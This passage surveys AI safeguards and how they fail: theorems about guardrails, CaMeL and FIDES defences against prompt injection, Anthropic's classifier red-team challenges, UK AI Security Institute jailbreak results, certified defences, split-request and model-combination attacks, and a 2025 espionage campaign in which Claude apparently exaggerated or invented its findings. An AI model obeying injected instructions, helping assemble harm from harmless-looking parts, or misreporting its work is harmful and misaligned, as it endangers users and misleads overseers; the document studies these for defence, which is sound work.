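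### Vassilev's version of Gödel's theorem

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, arguing that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompts will get past them.

Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, if the rules are strong enough and a computer can check the proofs. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin found such statements about the lengths of programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing a string of a million random digits almost always takes a program nearly as long as the string. Chaitin showed that beyond some length, which depends on the rules, no proof can establish that a particular string needs a program that long.

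Vassilev adapts this to prompts in four steps:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy also blocks.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that prints x is longer than n bits.
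3. Write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until a checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then prints x. Most of this program stays the same whatever n is, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits if n is a million. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits.
4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would print a prompt that no such program can print. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of any of these true statements.

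The argument shows that a checker cannot prove certain truths about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. A guardrail has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, and it does not need that length to do so. The proof takes all its examples from prompts that the policy already blocks, and the program in step 3 has to be able to list those prompts.

Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so all four steps apply, yet a one-line filter blocks them all. The policy would miss dangerous requests that avoid the word, but the theorem does not address this mismatch between the policy and its purpose.

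Vassilev also argues, less formally, that a finite set of rules cannot account for the endless ambiguity of language. This is true if each rule covers only one case. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist covers a set of dangerous programs defined by their behaviour, because every such set is infinite. But a single rule can cover infinitely many prompts, as the ban on "bomb" does. Ambiguity is a real problem for filters, but the evidence for this comes more from successful attacks, some of which Vassilev cites, than from Gödel's theorem.

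A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and in principle a complete list could sort them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million of them, there are 10^5,000,000 prompts of the maximum length alone, so Vassilev is right that no organisation can test them all. But this is a limit on resources, not on what is provable. The proof is also flawed, because in one of its two cases the "truth" that the checker fails to verify is false, so the checker correctly rejects it.

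Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for new adversarial prompts and update their policies to cover them, because the proof gives attackers no method for finding prompts that work. This advice does not depend on the theorem, and it makes sense if every defence has some weakness but no single attack defeats them all.

### Why "measure zero" does not mean unreachable

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) offers five mathematical arguments that alignment through machine learning is impossible. In the first, which is geometric, each possible setting of a neural network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Yao claims that the robustly safe settings have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line on a page takes up no area. If so, training would almost certainly miss them.

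The proof contradicts itself. Under its definitions, a network is robustly safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and the margin changes continuously with the weights. A network with a margin of 2ε would therefore stay above ε after any sufficiently small change to its weights, so it would lie inside a region of safe networks that has volume. But the proof requires that arbitrarily small changes can push the margin below ε, which is possible only if the margin was exactly ε.

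Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the claim that safe policies form a set of measure zero. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%. Random sampling would almost never find even one member of a set of measure zero, although the experiment used a looser standard of safety than the theorem.

Even a set that really has measure zero can be easy to reach. Suppose a developer wants to fit a line y = ax + b that passes exactly through the origin. The settings with b = 0 have no area in the plane of all pairs (a, b), so picking a and b at random will almost never produce one. But the developer can guarantee b = 0 by leaving b out of the model. Training can also get as close as desired, because it follows the slope of an objective instead of picking settings at random. For example, fitting the line to data from y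 = 2x moves a towards 2 and b towards 0.

Yao's claim about training paths needs a stronger assumption than that the safe set has measure zero. An imaginary plane across the middle of a room has no volume, but anyone who walks from one end to the other crosses it. Yao therefore assumes in the appendix that the safe set's dimension is more than one below that of the whole space, and gives a motivation for this assumption but doesn't prove it.

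Another of the five arguments, a more credible one, shows that checking an arbitrary, highly flexible system for perfect safety can take an infeasible amount of computation. But like the halting problem, it concerns arbitrary systems, which developers do not have to build.

### Refusing whatever cannot be verified

Undecidability means that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. It does not stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, and a gatekeeper can reject every program it cannot verify. For example, the gatekeeper could admit only programs whose code contains no instruction to open the safe. This check always finishes and never admits an unsafe program. It rejects the Goldbach program, which contains that instruction, whether or not the conjecture is true.

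However, it also rejects harmless programs, such as one that opens the safe only if 1 equals 2. Pérez-Acle suggests that instead of judging every program, a gatekeeper can aim for a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Whether such a list exists depends on what people need the programs to do.

Better rules can admit more safe programs, but no set of rules can admit all of them without also admitting unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that if a set of checkable rules takes n bits to write down and never admits an unsafe program, it excludes some safe program about n bits long. Amer and colleagues prove that when a chatbot's policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. They add that refusing is not always safe, because the blocked outputs may include a warning or a remedy that somebody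 needed.

Some rules can be enforced exactly without predicting what a program will do. A monitor that sees every action before it happens can let the program run and stop it just before it opens the safe. Amer and colleagues show that this works for any policy that names the forbidden actions, if the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. Such a monitor helps less when the harm lies in what an answer means, because it would then have to judge the meaning.

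### Systems designed to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems only from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Its main example of such a property is halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always stops, and so does any finite chain of such networks. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, but developers already prevent this by cutting it off after a fixed number of steps.

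An agent that calls a model repeatedly brings back the halting problem, because the outer loop may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state. They also suggest giving the system an objective in which the penalty for running longer eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter guarantees halting whatever the model does, but the objective does so only if the system pursues it.

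If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, a developer could in principle check its answer to every input. For inputs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, that would take about 10^301 checks. The limit on input length is essential. For example, a program could take any even number above 2, test whether it is the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it is not. This program halts on every input, but proving that it never opens the safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture.

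Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each answer as the system produces it. A judge program approves or rejects the answer, and the system replaces any rejected answer with a harmless one approved in advance. If the judge is always right, the system never gives a bad answer. Nobody has such a judge for human values, and they say defining one is the main difficulty. They report no experiments, and they state that guaranteeing a system halts makes its alignment checkable but does not make it aligned.

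### What CaMeL guarantees

The approach is more practical when the property to check is narrower. An AI agent that reads email or web pages may come across text written by an attacker and obey it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In 2025 Debenedetti and co-workers introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which blocks certain kinds of prompt injection by design. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from a security firm, describe how it works:

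1. A "privileged" language model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. A separate "quarantined" model handles untrusted content, such as emails, and returns information in a fixed format.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may use it, and checks every use of a tool against a policy before allowing it.

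According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a study of AI agent security, the privileged model in this kind of design never reads untrusted data directly, and the quarantined model cannot use tools. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give an example of an attack this prevents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A user asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager, but one of the emails contains an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger. Under CaMeL's design, the model that decides which tools to use never sees that instruction, so the instruction cannot add a step to the plan.

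The software only has to track where each piece of data came from, which it can do mechanically. It never has to determine whether the email is malicious, which may be impossible to do reliably. The protection therefore does not depend on how cleverly the attacker words the email, as long as the labels are correct, the policies are suitable and the software has no errors. Tallam and Miller point out that nobody has formally verified CaMeL's implementation, and recommend a machine-checked proof.

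### The cost in completed tasks

Tallam and Miller report that an agent protected by CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face prompt injection. They attribute many of the failures to a default policy that rejects any tool call whose inputs come from untrusted data, however small the risk. They give no figure for the same agent without CaMeL, so readers cannot tell how many tasks the protection prevented the agent from completing.

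Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, measured that loss of usefulness for FIDES, a system with a similar design. In their tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded without protection. With FIDES and its policies in force, the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was real. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

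| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

When Costa and colleagues added policy checks to the ordinary agent, its average completion rate across the four types fell from 84% to 42%. FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planning model where it can, raised the rate to 50%. Many of the remaining failures were deliberate refusals. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants an agent to do. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes in using the system. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's stronger o1 model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, so better models may reduce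 some of the loss in completion rate.

### Harms outside the guarantee

An attacker who cannot change what the agent does may still be able to change what it reports. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. Tallam and Miller warn that a summary might also repeat the attacker's instruction to a person, who then follows it.

Secrets can also leak indirectly. If an agent repeats a harmless step as many times as a secret number specifies, anyone who can count the steps learns the number. Error messages and running times can also give information away. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that most systems of this type tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run. At that rate, 14 runs could be enough to reveal a four-digit PIN. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data does not flow directly to people who should not see it.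 They consider preventing indirect leaks too restrictive, because it would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

Both systems also trust the user. They protect the user from attackers who tamper with what the agent reads, but they do not prevent misuse by the user. If someone asks for malware, both systems treat the request as trusted input and do not mark it as harmful. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests for suspicious phrases and links, but the protection would then again depend on recognising malicious text.

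## Deployed safeguards under repeated attack

CaMeL and FIDES leave misuse by the user to other safeguards, mostly filters that try to recognise harmful requests and answers. The theorems about filters do not establish how long a real filter will withstand repeated attacks by skilled people, so developers and outside testers attack systems and record how much effort a success takes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published results from several such tests of its own filters.

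### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is not. Training then has four steps:

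1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automated tools translate and reword these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The team adds a large pool of harmless text, so that the filters do not learn to block too much.
4. The team trains two language models on the result, one to judge prompts and one to judge answers.

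After each token, the output filter estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new training data.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of prompts from people who had attacked the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. An input filter cut it to 2%, and adding the output filter brought it to 0.5%.

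### The tests of 2025

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Each tried to find a single method to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about such weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. In some of the best reports, participants had exploited the team's grading method more than any weakness in the filters.

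However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for deployment. One reported attack also appeared to succeed until the team found a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged an answer. A well-trained filter can still fail because of the software around it.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a change small enough to be due to chance, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them.

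In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for a week to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that was borderline universal. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could normally repair them.

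### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that some answers look harmless when a filter checks them without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore use a filter that reads the question and answer together. This took 50% more computing than the older pair of filters, so they added a first check, which uses little computing, to select the conversations that need closer attention.

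In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the guarded model as it writes. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score.

The probe and the filter work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. A probe also has access to the model's internal activity, which the theorems about weaker filters assume a filter lacks.

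The table compares the four designs the team tested. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Added computing (older pair = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
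| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. The final design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older pair added about 23.7%, as the 2025 version did. It refuses one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are justified, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower.

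The evidence that the final design is more robust is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. At the previous design's rate of flaws per attempt, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 flaws on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 48%. Even at the older pair's rate, that chance would have been about 12%. The tests also used different questions, rewards and protected models.

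Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in the table therefore does not mean that no universal jailbreak exists.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Outside testers have been more successful. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of testing. These jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

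Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse requests, because a publicly known weakness still worked. For another leading model, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and a newly developed jailbreak. This roughly fortyfold increase comes from two selected models and is not an industry average.

Biological misuse is among the best-defended domains. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Filters may cover only one kind of request, and a domain with few legitimate uses is easier to block. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute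 attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its experts later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

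Penligent, a security firm, describes a similar result in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. These results concern cyber misuse and are not evidence of whether the seven-hour figure for biological misuse has since risen or fallen.

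The cost of jailbreaking a model still varies widely between developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across all domains, and $24 for cyber misuse alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

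### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

GPT-5.6 withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, but the institute's experts had broken its safeguards in every round before launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference. But the toolkit recombines known techniques, while an expert can study how a particular defence responds and look for its weak points. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

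Attackers see which attempts fail and change them until one works. The attacks a defence faces after release therefore depend on the defence, and a list written beforehand cannot include them. If a defence blocked all of 1,000 known attacks, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of attacks would succeed, but only if attackers picked at random from the same source as those 1,000.

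Developers may also fit a defence to the same attacks they use to test it. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, chose the weights for some combinations of filters by minimising the success of the attacks they used to compare those combinations. This probably made little difference to the result for the best combination, since equal weights did almost as well. With more settings to adjust, however, the results could become much too optimistic.

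A stricter test lets the attackers adapt to each defence. In 2025, Nasr and co-workers tested twelve published defences this way and got past most of them. Anthropic's 2025 results show why both kinds of test are useful, since a filter can stop most attempts and still be beaten eventually. Anthropic used generated attacks to measure how often an attempt succeeds, and a public challenge to measure whether anyone could succeed after thousands of hours.

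### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak might do less harm if it also made the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the performance models lose when jailbroken shrinks as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

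The strongest attack tested was the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which reduced the score of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's latest deployed filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Versions of the attack that evaded the filter more often did no more damage to the model's performance.

Answering multiple-choice questions is only a stand-in for helping with a weapon. The losses were generally larger on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues also scored each jailbreak by the best of ten ways of asking, which favours the attacker. Even so, they recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks making a model less capable in their arguments that it is safe.

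### What a certified defence certifies

A certified defence is proven to withstand every attack of a specified kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that resembles SmoothLLM. The system repeatedly hides all but k randomly chosen tokens of the user's text, decides each time whether to comply or refuse, and follows the majority decision. Changing only a few tokens does not affect the samples in which those tokens are hidden.

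If the text has N tokens and the attacker changes R of them, the probability that a sample contains none of the changed tokens is

P₀ = C(N − R, k)/C(N, k).

The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − P₀ of the samples. Each sample that switches sides takes one vote from the majority and gives one to the minority, so the decision is certain to stand if

majority share − minority share > 2(1 − P₀).

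Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and 99% of samples lead to refusal while 1% do not, a margin of 0.98. If each sample keeps ten tokens, the system will still refuse after any six token changes. If each sample keeps 50, a single changed token appears in half of the samples, so refusal is no longer guaranteed after even one change. The defence is strongest when each sample keeps very few tokens, but this makes the request harder for the model to understand. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the model to judge incomplete text.

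Their published condition is more lenient, requiring only that the margin exceed 1 − 2P₀, which is not enough. Consider a text of four tokens, with one kept each time, where three of the four lead to refusal. The margin is 0.5. If the attacker changes two tokens, P₀ is 0.5, so the published condition requires a margin above 0 and certifies the refusal. But if the attacker replaces two of the three tokens that led to refusal, three of the four may lead to compliance. Any certificate calculated from the published condition may therefore overstate robustness.

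The experimental results do not depend on this condition. The defence reduced the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Meta's Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests.

Even a correct certificate covers only texts that differ from a given one in at most R tokens, so it does not cover a complete rewording with the same meaning. It also does not show that the original decision was right. If the system wrongly complies with a harmful request, the certificate guarantees that it will also comply with slightly altered versions. Because the system estimates the shares from a limited number of samples, the guarantee holds only with high confidence, typically 99.9%.

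### Several models checking each other

Researchers also use "debate" to mean a group discussion among several instances of a model, which could serve as another safeguard. The instances discuss a request, and the system gives an answer only if a majority approves it. If a jailbreak works on one instance, the others can object.

As with layers of defence, the extra models help only if they do not all fail together. If a jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on each of three models and their failures are independent, it works on a majority 2.8% of the time. If an adversary already controls one of the three, the jailbreak has to work on only one of the other two, which happens 19% of the time even if the models never influence each other.

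Discussion can make this better or worse. In tests by Carro and colleagues, it helped mixed panels of model judges but not panels of identical models. Those panels decided factual questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about harmful requests. In a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that messages between agents can spread adversarial behaviour beyond the agent that an attacker first compromised.

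The experiments with two small models also show a limit of voting on the final answer. A defence could block an unsafe answer while the agent's plans, stored memory or use of tools remained unsafe, so a group of models would have to check those as well.

### Inevitable failure or rising cost

Three findings support the view that safeguards always fail eventually: the institute's unbroken record, the experts' success in getting past Anthropic's newer filters, and the automated attack that left the model's abilities almost intact. They show a pattern in the systems tested so far, but they don't prove that the safeguards on every future system will fail. None of these jailbreaks is known to defeat every defence, so developers can still repair the weaknesses that testers find.

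Another view is that safeguards don't have to last forever, as long as breaking them takes more resources than attackers have. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society prepares before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer is temporary because the cost of building a model with any given capability tends to fall.

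Partial protection may also matter more than it seems, because a dangerous project can require many correct answers. The best participant in Anthropic's first test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project required ten such answers and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model and stress that it is only illustrative. The protection is lost if the attacker has a universal jailbreak or can get the missing answers elsewhere.

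Because nearly every system can be broken, it is more useful to measure how much effort an attack takes. But a jailbreak may take less effort to use than to find, since one expert can spend seven hours finding it and then share it with people who have no expertise. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating scale that scores the effort of finding a jailbreak separately from the effort of using it. The scale comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also gives a jailbreak little weight if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

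By these standards, current protection is still limited. A requirement of seven hours of expert work or $14,000 would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. Making attacks slower and more expensive helps most when the developer notices an attack early, fixes the weakness before the method spreads and bans the accounts involved. It helps much less if the attacker can get the same assistance from a competing model that costs $58 to break.

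## Misuse through harmless-looking requests and altered weights

An attacker can misuse a model without a jailbreak in two ways. They can combine answers that are each acceptable on their own into something harmful, or they can retrain a model whose weights are public until it stops refusing.

### When the harm lies in the combination

Isaac Asimov described a loophole in his fictional laws against robots harming people. Several robots could together poison someone if each carried out a task that seemed innocent to it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) cites this as an early version of an attack on language models.

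A filter usually judges one piece of text at a time and lets it through if it belongs to a permitted set P. But a harmful text w may have the form

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where the e's are its parts and S is the structure that joins them. If every part belongs to P and the user asks for each in a separate conversation, the filter passes them all. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but backup software encrypts files too. A developer who banned every function that ransomware might use would ban a good deal of ordinary programming. So a filter can judge every single answer correctly and still let a user obtain w.

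Glukhov and colleagues also prove that whether an answer is harmful can depend on what its reader knows. A harmless-looking text might be a harmful one in code, because for any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns one into the other. If the filter must block whatever a user could decode into something forbidden, and users might know any code, it has to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user specifies and that the filter checks only the model's answers. It doesn't cover a filter that also checks the user's instructions, but users can still get past such a filter by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

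That attack is limited because the user has to know the structure S and which parts to ask for. For example, a user who asks for individual letters can arrange them into instructions for a weapon only if they already have the instructions. The model adds something only when the parts contain knowledge or skill the attacker lacks, and Glukhov and colleagues say this has to be assessed case by case.

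In principle, a developer could restrict the model to a list of approved answers and check every combination in advance. But 1,000 answers can form about 8 trillion sets of five, and few people would want to use a model so restricted.

### Combining two safe models

An attacker may also use a second model to do what the first one refuses. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies but often fails. The capable model does the difficult, harmless part of a task, and the weaker model does the easy, malicious part.

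Each of the 300 tasks in the main test was to write a working program that contained a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, almost always refused and never succeeded. Meta's Llama 2 70B usually complied but succeeded only 2.0% of the time. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama then altered it, the pair succeeded 42.7% of the time. When Llama did both stages itself, it succeeded 3.3% of the time, so most of the gain came from Opus's ability and little from splitting up the task.

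This was the largest gain of any pair. With help from Opus, Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% to 49.7%, but Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. In a separate test on hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for its weaker member alone. Language models wrote the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the results, because hiring security experts would have cost too much. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but grading errors would have to be very one-sided to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

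Opus wrote nothing malicious in these combinations. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm, and better refusal training would not help unless the model also refused ordinary programming work.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, later tested newer models on biology. They first built a new question set because two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of a leading misuse dataset without refusing. From 4,800 generated questions, they kept 50 that safety-trained models refused, weak models usually got wrong and several strong models answered the same way. In the split attack, a weak model broke each question into smaller, harmless-looking ones, put those to the strong model and used the replies to choose a final answer. The table shows the share of correct answers,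 with ranges covering two versions of the attack.

| Strong model | Direct question | Best ordinary jailbreak | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3–50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6–46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0–68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3–82.0% |

Splitting helped most against GPT-5, which resisted the other attacks best. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, an ordinary jailbreak worked better.

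The rise from 1.3% overstates how much GPT-5 helped, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. With four options per question, as in the dataset that Brown and colleagues adapted, guessing would score 25%, so the gain over guessing is 20 to 26 percentage points. The test is also small, its answer key is based on agreement between models, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

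### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes real attackers who split up their work in this way. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is backed by the Chinese state. The group had built software that divided computer intrusions into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

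The operators also falsely claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Such testing is legitimate if the client has agreed to it, but the model had no way to check. The campaign was therefore partly harm by combination and partly a jailbreak through a false story.

According to Anthropic, the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

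The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, but a day later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even that rate is conspicuous, and an attacker who sent a few requests a day would have been harder to notice.

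Outsiders questioned how much the AI had contributed and how much anyone could verify. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an attack. He added that existing tools can detect the techniques, which were standard. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks the AI had accelerated. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) pointed out that without such indicators, organisations cannot tell whether they were victims. He suggested that the AI's unreliability might explain the low success rate.

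Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with its partners. He also said that people had built the attack software, and that building it was the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

None of these critics disputes that the attackers split up their requests, though the public evidence for it comes only from Anthropic. The method has apparently spread since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the same way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. After analysing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the ability to orchestrate the work, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk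 ones.

### Monitoring across requests and accounts

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, where defenders cannot block every attack and rely on monitoring users and controlling access. A monitor that records an account's requests can detect when harmless parts begin to form something harmful. Brown and colleagues call this a stateful defence and consider it promising when all the attacker's requests come from one account.

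An agent that carries out an attack also leaves more evidence than a chatbot that gives advice. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that an agent working through a task split across requests typically does something harmful, such as accessing credentials, several requests before it finishes. A monitor may therefore be able to stop the attack in time without guessing its final purpose.

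*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves how much weaker monitoring becomes when an attacker uses accounts that the provider cannot link. Suppose that three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program. They could belong to three programmers who have never met, or to one attacker who puts the answers together on a private computer. The provider receives exactly the same requests in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them however thoroughly it analyzes the requests.

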